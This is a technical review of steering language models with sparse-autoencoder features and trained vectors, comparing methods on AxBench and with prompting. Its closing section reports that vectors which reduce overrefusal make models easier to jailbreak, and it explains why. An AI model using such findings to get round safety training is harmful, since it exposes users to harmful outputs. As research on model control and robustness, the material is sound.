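Arad and colleagues call the first kind an *input feature* and the second an *output feature*. To tell them apart, they first find the words that a feature's direction promotes, using a method called the *logit lens*. This treats the decoder vector $d_f$ as if it were the final activation and applies the model's last normalisation step and unembedding matrix to it:

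$$\ell(d_f) = W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d_f).$$

The result is one score per vocabulary entry. Let $L_f$ be the 20 tokens with the highest scores. For the "primary" feature, the top five are all spellings of "primary".

The *input score* measures how far the tokens that activate the feature match this list. The researchers take between 20 and 100 sentences where the feature was strongly active, pick the most strongly activating token in each, and call the resulting set $T$. The score is the share of these tokens that appear in the list:

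$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L_f\}|}{|T|}.$$

The *output score* measures how far steering with the feature raises the tokens in the list. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the feature up strongly. They then find the token in $L_f$ that the model now ranks highest. If $r$ is its rank among all possible next tokens, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, then

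$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{steered}} - P_{\mathrm{unsteered}}.$$

In practice, the rank has little effect on the score. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rank no lower than 100th, and Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is above 0.999. On a neutral prompt, the unsteered term is close to zero. The output score is therefore roughly the highest probability that the steered model assigns to any token on the list. Computing it takes one run of the model per feature and requires no examples of the concept.

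The "primary" feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

### Where output features occur

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of each model, features typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between tended to score low on both.

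A feature with a low score may still be useful for steering. Both scores depend on a list of 20 tokens, so a feature that changes the topic or tone over several sentences could score low because it favours no particular word. This may be why Ronge and colleagues had the most success steering Llama 3.1 8B in its middle layers and found that steering in late layers had little effect. How each group set the steering strength may also matter. Arad and colleagues scaled the steering at each token to the strongest feature already active there. Ronge and colleagues chose coefficients directly, and they observed that feature strengths grow with depth, so the same coefficient is relatively weaker in a late layer.

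A few features score high on both measures, which might seem ideal for steering. But in Gemma 2 2B, a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses", and one whose top token was "missions" produced "statement". Both words were further down the features' lists, so they counted towards the output score. To check for a general pattern, Arad and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

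$$\mathrm{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{p(a, b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Features with high input scores tended to produce words that often accompany their top token, whatever their output score. Features with high output scores and low input scores usually produced the top token itself. A feature may therefore detect the word that comes before the one it produces.

### Different effects at different strengths

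Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with the feature once, at a moderate strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that this tests only one cell of a larger grid. The columns are steering strengths, and the rows are a single feature, several features together, and a random direction of comparable size.

One of their examples is a feature in Qwen3 1.7B that was active when the model disclaimed having thoughts or feelings, so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and added different multiples of the feature's direction:

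| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500, the model began to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection", whereas a direction that simply produced disclaimers should have kept them common. The text also deteriorated. Only 12 of 96 answers passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual tests for loops and very short answers flagged none of the answers at +500.

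The clearest example is a feature with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B. Steering against it at −200 reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%, as expected from its label. Steering also made the model speak as "we" in every answer, compared with 6% of answers without steering, although nothing in the label suggests this effect. Of the 36 steered answers, 89% passed the quality check.

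Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen can't say how often this happens. They screened the 50 Qwen features most closely associated with the model's introspective style and found no further convincing case. But the screen was a weak test, because most of the text was already repetitive at the strengths that changed its style. It also couldn't have detected their own Qwen example, because they looked for features whose associated words became less common, and in that example the words became more common. Another feature, labelled as being about humans creating art, behaved roughly as expected across the whole range of strengths.

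Combining features produced another effect that the labels didn't suggest. Three Qwen features were labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Steering against any one of them at −500 left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but steering against all three at −500 sometimes replaced the quantities and ingredients with meaningless codes. A detector for such codes flagged 7 of 72 answers across six prompts, compared with 6 of 2,400 answers for random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount. Five other sets of three features produced no such codes in 360 answers, although they damaged the text in other ways.

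Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude more than their experiment supports when they say that the three features are jointly necessary for filling a text with meaningful content. They subtracted the features' directions at every token, even where the features were off, so setting the features to zero would be a better test of whether the model needs them. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering against one feature also caused about as much damage as steering against three when the total size of the push was the same.

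### Interpretability across 90 SAEs

Individual cases can't show whether more interpretable features are generally better for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu et al., 2025) compared 90 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token.

For each SAE, a language model described 1,000 features and used its descriptions to predict which other passages would activate them. The interpretability score was the accuracy of these predictions. The researchers then steered with 100 of the features and scored the results using AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. In AxBench, a language model gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean,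 so it is zero if any rating is zero.

To compare the two rankings, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$. For every pair of SAEs, it checks whether the more interpretable one also steers better:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54. For SAEs with about 520 or 820 active features per token, it was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

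Interpretability therefore only weakly predicts steering. The comparison also uses averages over many features in each SAE, so it doesn't show whether the most interpretable features within one SAE steer best. Arad and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Paulo and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the quality of activation-based explanations had a weak *negative* correlation with the features' causal role.

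### Selecting features by their effect

Defenders of SAEs can reasonably reply that an SAE contains thousands of features, and researchers don't have to steer with the bad ones. If activations are a poor basis for selecting and labelling features, researchers can use the features' effects instead.

Arad and colleagues tested this by discarding features with low output scores. Without a filter, a 20-token text steered with a random feature contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from that feature's list. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping random sets of the same size made no significant difference. Some of the improvement comes from the filter favouring late layers, where the unfiltered average was about 0.8. The test is also partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list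 of tokens.

AxBench provides a more independent test, because its judge looks for a described concept instead of listed tokens. The table gives average scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain over the SAE scores published in AxBench, 0.191 and 0.140. But the strictest filter multiplied the score of their own unfiltered features by only about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. They suggest that the two baselines may differ because of the choice of instructions or instability in the judge.

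The filter also removes concepts from the average. If a concept's only feature has a low output score, the user knows not to rely on it but still has no way to steer towards that concept. Even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features in the random sample. The higher average shows that the output score helps predict which features will work, but not that SAEs can steer towards more concepts.

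Wang and colleagues propose a selection rule that doesn't look at particular words. They define a model's *token confidence* from the $k$ most probable next tokens, and measure how much it changes when they turn up a feature:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathrm{top}\,k} \log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\mathrm{steered}} - C_k^{\mathrm{unsteered}}.$$

They favour features with a large change in either direction. This identifies features that strongly affect the prediction, but not what the effect is. The average AxBench scores improved on all three models:

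| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues claim an average improvement of 52.52% over selection by output score, but the scores in this table work out to improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. There may also be some selection on the outcome, because they ranked the features into tiers, tested how well subsets of them steered, and kept the best subset for each SAE.

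They also report that the link between interpretability and steering disappears after this selection ($\tau = -0.07$), but this $\tau$ compares interpretability with the *percentage gain* from selection, not with the final steering score. An SAE that improves from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.40 gains only 100% but still steers better. Interpretability therefore doesn't predict an SAE's percentage gain from selection, but it may still matter among features that steer well.

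### Adding a feature's neighbours

Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection (NIFS), Liu and colleagues' correction for feature splitting, also tries to improve the selection. It starts with the ranking from an existing method and draws up a pool of more than $k$ candidates, where $k$ is the number of features it needs. It then works down the ranking, adding each feature to a core set along with the features in the pool whose directions are most similar to it, until there are $k$ features in total. Neighbours of the highest-ranked features therefore replace some of the features that the original ranking would have selected.

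Liu and colleagues compared the features with linear classifiers for the same tasks. The features most similar to a classifier's direction were usually near the top of the ranking, but a few were far down. They take this as a sign that the ranking overlooks useful features, although the comparison measures only similarity, not whether those features steer well.

The experiments tested NIFS with four ranking methods on three tasks: changing sentiment, reducing toxicity, and handling conflicts between the prompt and the model's stored knowledge. On Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, NIFS improved the success rate in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, with a median of about 1.2. Fluency barely changed. On Gemma 3 12B, NIFS helped in 11 of 12 comparisons, usually by less than 2 points.

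Adding more features indiscriminately didn't have the same effect. In one toxicity test on Gemma 2 2B, the original ranking by difference of means had a success rate of 68.6%, and NIFS had 70.2%. Using ten times as many features lowered the rate to 66.2%, and replacing the neighbours with random features from the pool gave 67.0%. But NIFS gained only 0.02 points in the main results for the same model, task and ranking method, so the size of the benefit isn't stable.

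Features selected for a task can also have labels that seem unrelated to it. Of the five top-ranked features for reducing toxicity on Gemma 2 2B, two had plausible labels, anger and vulgar sexual language. The other three were labelled as art and design, differing values in relationships, and medical test results. NIFS paired the medical feature with a punctuation feature, at a cosine similarity of 0.44, and the anger feature with a profanity feature, at only 0.20. Since similarity sets the weight, the punctuation feature kept more of its original strength than the profanity feature did. Either these labels are wrong or the ranking includes features that have little to do with toxicity. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that NIFS can't make up for a poor initial selection.

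### How much better selection can repair

The results partly support the defenders' reply. Many features do steer the output, and a test of their effects that takes little compute is a more reliable way to find them than reading their labels. Better labels also help. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled features using tagged forum posts and brought SAE steering close to LoRA on AxBench, though their full method also discards features with low output scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, whose work Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen discuss, describe features by their effects on the output, an approach that could also correct labels like "primary".

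But this repair gives up much of the original argument. If users must test a feature's effect before trusting it, its activity on a concept only makes it a candidate for testing. Ronge and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend studying how features affect outputs before asking what they represent. They cite earlier evidence from Templeton and colleagues, who found that the effect of removing a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet correlated much better with an estimate of its influence on the output than with how active it was.

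Testing has limits too. An output score comes from one prompt and one strength, and it measures only how much a feature promotes listed words, so it can't predict side effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had to vary the strength and read the answers to discover that the Gemma feature made the model speak as "we". In one of Ronge and colleagues' examples, a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1 and to tennis at 2. They generated only one continuation per setting, so the soccer answer may have been chance. Checking this would require repeated samples at several strengths, as would checking any other feature that a user wanted to rely on.

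## How well feature steering controls output

A steered answer succeeds only if it contains the intended concept, still does what the user asked and reads as ordinary text. Tamkin and colleagues' word counts for topic codes measured only the first of these, and the output score measures only part of that. When Jørgensen and Hansen turned up a feature for China in Gemma 2 9B and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing, which would score as a complete success on a count of references to China.

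### The AxBench score

AxBench, the steering benchmark from the previous section, uses GPT-4o-mini to give each answer its three ratings from 0 to 2. With $c$ for the concept rating, $i$ for instruction-following and $f$ for fluency, the overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}, \qquad \text{or } 0 \text{ if any rating is } 0.$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give $3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5$. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. The Beijing guide got 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored 0. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified an alcohol feature instead and asked for the French for "good evening", the model correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5.

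*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses separate ratings for concept, instruction and fluency because a judge that gave a single rating usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. Without a fluency rating, a model could score well by producing disconnected words related to the concept and the question. The instruction rating measures only whether the answer is on topic, so a wrong answer to a factual question can get full marks on it.

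The only possible scores above zero are 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2, so a method's average score limits how many of its answers can have scored above zero. If the average is 0.165, at most 16.5% of the answers did, or about 8% if all of those answers were perfect.

### Twelve methods on the same concepts

Wu and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B (at layers 10 and 20) and Gemma 2 9B (at layers 20 and 31). For each of these four layers, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with labels written by language models. The concepts range from concrete ones, such as "C/C++ programming syntax elements", to vague ones, such as "Statements or phrases involving the act of saying or expressing something".

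For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that contain it, and the Gemma model itself wrote 72 ordinary answers. The 144 examples for each concept cost less than one cent. The steered model then responded to ten everyday instructions from a public test set, writing up to 128 tokens for each at 14 steering strengths. The researchers used five instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to compute the score.

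The twelve methods fall into several groups:

- **Prompting.** GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt that tells the model to work the concept into its answers, and this goes before the instruction.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers tried full fine-tuning, LoRA, and LoReFT, which leaves the weights alone and trains small edits to the activations at several layers.
- **SAE features.** One version uses the feature whose label supplied the concept. The other, SAE-A, uses the labelled examples to find the feature that best detects the concept.
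- **Single directions from labelled examples.** These are the difference of means, the weights of a linear classifier (a *probe*), two methods based on principal component analysis (PCA and LAT), a supervised steering vector (SSV) trained to make the concept answers more likely, and ReFT-r1, a new method that Wu and colleagues propose.

The table gives the average steering scores. The last column shows results from a separate test of how well each method *detects* the concept in a text. Each value is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

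| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.938 |
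| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.695 |
| SAE-A | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.917 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.712 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.652 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.940 |
| SSV | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.912 |

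Prompting had the highest average score, followed by the three kinds of fine-tuning. ReFT-r1 was the only single-direction method that came near them. SAE features scored about a fifth as much as prompting and also trailed the difference of means, which requires only computing two averages. In a concept-by-concept comparison, with ties counted as half, the difference of means beat the SAE feature 58.7% of the time, ReFT-r1 81.8% and prompting 94.5%. The difference of means clearly outperformed SAEs at the earlier layer of each model but only slightly at the later layer.

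Wu and colleagues steered by adding a multiple of the feature's direction. They also tried clamping, the operation behind Golden Gate Claude, but clamping averaged only 0.088. The large gap is surprising because the two operations are identical wherever the feature is off, and most of the test instructions are unrelated to the concept. The gap may come partly from the strengths they tried, which went up to 5 times the feature's maximum for adding and 100 times for clamping. The two scores were close at layer 31 of the larger model, at 0.140 and 0.120.

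### Good detectors and poor steering vectors

Some of the best detectors in the table are among the worst at steering. The probe detects concepts about as well as the difference of means, but its steering score is less than half as high. Choosing the SAE feature that best detects the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

One likely reason is that a probe, like an SAE's encoder vector, can gain accuracy by subtracting overlapping features, so steering with it would also suppress those features. A detector can also rely on something that accompanies the concept but doesn't affect what the model writes next. The difference of means is less prone to the first problem because it is the average change in activations when the concept is present, although it also includes any other differences between the two sets of texts.

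ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning) trains a single vector $w$ to do both jobs. At each token $j$, it computes a detection value

$$a_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_j \cdot w).$$

During training, it averages the $k$ largest detection values in the text and adds that multiple of $w$ at every token:

$$h_j' = h_j + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m \in \mathrm{top}\,k} a_m\Big)\, w.$$

Suppose a text has detection values of 0, 5, 0.5, 3 and 0, and $k = 2$. The average of the two largest is 4, so $4w$ is added at every token. The training loss falls as the steered model gets better at predicting the actual answer. It also penalises detection values outside the top $k$, here only the 0.5, which pushes the values towards being large on a few tokens and zero on the rest. After training, the user sets the strength by hand, as with any other steering vector.

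When a text lacks the concept, $w$ should respond weakly and barely change the model. When the concept is present, $w$ should respond strongly, and the resulting change must help the model write such a text. Probes aren't trained to meet this last requirement, and neither are SAEs, which only have to reconstruct activations.

### Features labelled from forum tags

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench tested SAEs with bad labels. Wu and colleagues had raised this possibility in the AxBench paper, noting that Neuronpedia's labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the low SAE scores.

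Instead of asking a language model to describe each feature, Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. Users of these forums tag their posts, for example with "baseball". A feature counts as active on a post if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. The researchers then compare the posts where the feature is active with the posts that have a given tag. Let TP be the number of posts with both, FP the number where the feature is active but the tag is missing, and FN the number with the tag where the feature is inactive. The match score is

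$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + w\,\mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}, \qquad w = \frac{(1 - \pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1 - \pi)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a constant that the researchers set to 0.001. With $w = 1$, this is the ordinary F1 score. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a feature that is active on 80 of 100 tagged posts and on 10 untagged posts would have a calibrated score of 0.57, compared with an ordinary F1 of 0.84.

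According to the researchers, this heavy penalty for false positives favours a high threshold for counting a feature as active. The comparison then depends on posts that are mainly about the topic. Tags are more reliable for these posts, because users often leave out tags for topics that a post mentions only briefly.

They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum. They tested these on Gemma 2 9B with AxBench's ratings, clamping each feature at its own best strength. On several forums, the features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench (around 0.6 for this model, compared with less than 0.2 for SAEs), but prompting still did better. They tuned their method on seven of the forums and only at layer 32, but the results at layer 17 were similar.

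### Testing the rebuttal

One of Jørgensen and Hansen's explanations for the improvement, that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, is wrong. In AxBench's main results, Wu and colleagues chose the strength separately for every concept and method. They used a constant strength only while tuning the training settings of some of the other methods.

AxBench chose the steering strength less precisely than Jørgensen and Hansen did. It used five answers at each strength, while they generated 20 and repeatedly chose the strength using about 15 of them. Suppose a feature has a 15% chance of producing an answer that scores above zero at its best strength. All five answers would then score zero 44% of the time ($0.85^5 \approx 0.44$), so the choice would often miss that strength. With 15 answers, all would score zero only about 9% of the time.

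Most of the improvement must come from the features and their labels rather than from better tuning, because when Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's. The features that the tag method selected steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so the choice of features matters. The output score contributed only modestly, and using SAEs with fewer active features made little difference.

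The concepts changed along with the features, which makes the comparison less direct. AxBench starts from a list of concepts and tests each method on all of them. Jørgensen and Hansen start from about 131,000 features and keep the pairs that match best, so the matching determines which concepts are tested. These concepts are also easier, with labels such as "China", "dinosaur" and "formula-1", and prompting also scored higher on them. Easier labels aren't the whole explanation, though, because prompting had a clear lead over features in the concept rating with Neuronpedia labels, and that lead nearly disappeared with the new labels. Prompting still had the higher overall score, so most of its remaining lead must come from the instruction and fluency ratings.

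The rebuttal therefore shows that an SAE contains features that steer well and that people can find and label them correctly, but not that a user who needs a particular concept will find a feature for it. Arad and colleagues stayed closer to the original test by keeping AxBench's concepts, but they filtered by output score, so their result has the same limitation.

At layer 31, their strictest filter gave SAEs a score of 0.470, above ReFT-r1's 0.401. Their layer 20 comparison needs a small correction. They report reaching 90.7% of the best representation-based method's score, but their 0.546 is 90.7% of LoRA's 0.602 and only 87% of ReFT-r1's 0.630.

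The judge makes mistakes that affect both studies. Jørgensen and Hansen describe a feature for Spain that made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and one for sports medals that filled a calculation with gold, silver and bronze medals. The judge gave both answers a concept rating of 0. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates rated some answers higher than the judge did, but there was no clear evidence that the judge's ratings were biased towards one steering method.

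### Trained vectors that catch up with prompting

Later steering methods match prompting in some tests, but they use vectors trained for one concept at a time rather than SAE features. Much of the improvement comes from changes to how these vectors are trained.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train on pairs of answers to the same instruction $x$, one with the concept ($y^c$) and one without it ($y$). Their method, RePS, rewards the steered model for preferring the answer with the concept. Let $p_\Phi$ be the steered model's probability for an answer and $|y|$ the answer's length. RePS then maximises $\log \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and

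$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p_\Phi(y^c \mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_\Phi(y \mid x).$$

The weight $\beta$ is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model assigns the concept answer a low probability. Earlier preference methods kept the steered model close to the original. This conflicts with steering, because the original model is very unlikely to produce, for example, an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. RePS does not have this restriction. It also trains the same vector to suppress a concept, by removing the vector from the activations and rewarding the ordinary answer. The steering strength varies randomly during training.

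The supervised steering vector in AxBench scored 0.072 at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B when trained at a fixed strength of 1. Training at varying strengths raised the score to 0.663.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, learn the strength as well as the direction, so nobody has to choose it for each concept afterwards. Their method, PrOSV, adds the vector at only four prompt tokens, usually the first two and the last two, and at none of the generated tokens. The table gives their AxBench scores, some of which come from earlier papers.

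| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5 32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Vector trained at varying strengths | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| PrOSV with preference training | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| SAE feature, filtered by output score | – | 0.546 | – |

PrOSV beat prompting on the smallest and largest models but not on Gemma 2 9B. Its lead on Qwen was small, was measured on only 100 concepts, and depended on short instructions. When Bao and colleagues used mathematics problems with prompts of about 1,000 tokens, prompting scored 1.47 on Qwen and PrOSV scored 1.08. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored 1.33 and PrOSV scored 0.58.

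In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) try to make steering imitate prompting. They have a model answer with a steering prompt, then run the same answer through the model without that prompt. The difference in activations shows the prompt's effect at each token. This effect was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas additive steering changes the activations at every token equally.

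Their replacement adds a vector $z$ whose strength depends on the token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot w + b)\, z.$$

The gate resembles the one in DSAS, but DSAS learns where unwanted behaviour occurs, while Heyman and Vandeputte train $w$, $b$ and $z$ so that the steered activations match those under the prompt. Before training, they can discard cases where the prompt failed to produce the behaviour, so steering could in principle outperform the prompt. They report better results than existing steering methods on three benchmarks, and results that "compare favorably to prompting" on AxBench and on a test of personas. For some attributes, a single direction fit the activations poorly, and training on the text of the answers worked better than matching the activations.

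Unlike SAEs, all three methods need example answers for every concept. RePS and PrOSV use 72 pairs each, which a language model can write for very little money.

### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen say that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. AxBench also suits prompting well. Each concept is a short description, which the prompt contains and the judge compares with the answer. A feature could have a clear, consistent effect and still score zero because the description doesn't capture that effect. GPT-4o-mini also wrote both the prompts and the training examples, and rated the answers. If it interprets a concept in an unusual way, methods built on its text will reflect that interpretation, while SAE features won't.

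Other parts of the design favour steering. The strength of each steering method could be chosen from 14 values, while prompting used one automatically written prompt with nothing to tune. A person who tested several prompts for each concept could probably get better results from prompting.

Prompting is the right baseline for getting a model to mention a concept, whatever the reason for its advantage, because it is available for every chat model and requires no access to the activations. The objection to this baseline is stronger when the aim is to learn whether a feature has the effect its label describes. The prompting score is then irrelevant, because the prompt doesn't test the feature. A random direction or an unrelated feature would be a better control.

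The AxBench score also leaves out a possible advantage of steering. A user can change the numerical steering strength gradually, while a prompt has to express degree in words. AxBench keeps only the best strength for each concept, so it measures whether a method can produce a good answer but not how finely a user can adjust the effect. The curves for different strengths show that every method followed the instruction less well as the strength rose. At the earlier layers, even the concept rating eventually fell. ReFT-r1 had the best trade-off of the steering methods, with the highest concept rating at any given instruction rating.

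Prompting is also easier to override. Bao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the test instructions to tell the model to avoid the concept. Under these instructions, prompting performed worst of all the methods, and vectors that act on every token performed best. In the RePS experiments on suppressing a concept, the trained interventions also withstood attacks that defeated a system prompt. A developer might therefore accept a lower score on ordinary instructions in exchange for control that users can't easily override.

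### Auto Steer and combinations with a prompt

Steering and prompting can also work together, as they did in Panickssery and colleagues' test of corrigibility.

A small test of Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that steers with SAE features, found a similar gain but also a drawback. A user types a request such as "be funny", and the tool generates examples with and without that behaviour, finds the SAE features that distinguish them and sets their strengths. The test compared Auto Steer with adding the request to the end of the prompt. It used ten requests, with 30 questions for each, on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it showed the requested behaviour and for coherence.

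Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and still produced less of the requested behaviour than the prompt did. Combining the two produced the behaviour most strongly, but coherence was still reduced. On the larger model, Auto Steer also did worse than a simpler method, in which a language model picked three features from a list of ten. The test was a one-week project from January 2025 on a beta version of the tool, so the numbers are only a rough guide. The failures look familiar, however. For example, a story about a magical forest, steered towards creativity, became a string of words such as "ideas" and "creative".

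### Larger models and models in use

In AxBench, prompting rose from 0.698 at layer 10 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to 1.075 at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter one, while ReFT-r1 stayed at 0.63 and SAE features barely improved. If that trend continued, steering would fall further behind prompting as models grew. The Qwen results suggest the opposite, since prompting did no better at 32 billion parameters than on Gemma 2 9B, while PrOSV improved by about 0.2. But Qwen is a different model family and was tested on a different set of concepts, so neither trend is reliable.

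Another problem with SAE features is that their quality depends on the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with their method and a public set of SAEs, although the model is about the same size as Gemma 2 9B. AxBench may have had a milder version of this problem, because it steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B with SAEs trained on the base model, the only ones available.

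None of these comparisons includes a commercially deployed model. Golden Gate Claude was a public demonstration of feature steering, but it was brief and steered only one feature. The scores come from open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and may not apply to commercial models, which follow prompts better and would need their own SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend SAEs, don't recommend feature steering for production. They call it "controlled damage" to the model and consider it mainly useful in research, for checking whether a feature's label is correct.

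## What else changes when a model is steered

A steered model can go wrong in several ways even when it produces the intended concept. The text can break down into repetition or nonsense, which AxBench's fluency rating detects. The model can lose knowledge or reasoning ability while still writing fluently. Its behaviour on related matters can change, for example when a model steered to refuse harmful requests starts refusing harmless ones. The same intervention can also have different effects in different contexts, so testing it on a few prompts may not predict its effect on others. These changes disappear when the intervention ends, unlike the permanent loss of accuracy from adding a codebook to a model.

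### General, control and robust specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call an intervention specific if it changes only the property it targets. They distinguish three kinds of specificity. With *general specificity*, the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. With *control specificity*, it keeps closely related behaviour that should stay the same. With *robust specificity*, it keeps this related behaviour even when the inputs change, for example in an attack.

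The test case is overrefusal, which is when a chat model refuses a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should reduce these refusals, but the model should still refuse harmful requests, even when a user adds a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the model's safety training.

Goyal and Daumé tested five kinds of vector on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the five kinds also appeared in AxBench: the difference of means, the probe, the supervised steering vector and ReFT-r1. The fifth is the overrefusal vector minus whatever it shares with a vector for justified refusals.

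All the methods except the supervised steering vector clearly reduced overrefusal. The models mostly kept their general abilities and still refused most undisguised harmful requests. But jailbreaks worked better on every steered model. The safety score under attack fell by less than a tenth in the mildest case and by more than half in the worst. Adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the training examples didn't prevent this.

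A likely reason is that a jailbreak makes the model's activations for a harmful request more like those for a harmless one. When Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations in two dimensions, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to the harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region would then also make it more willing to answer the jailbroken ones.

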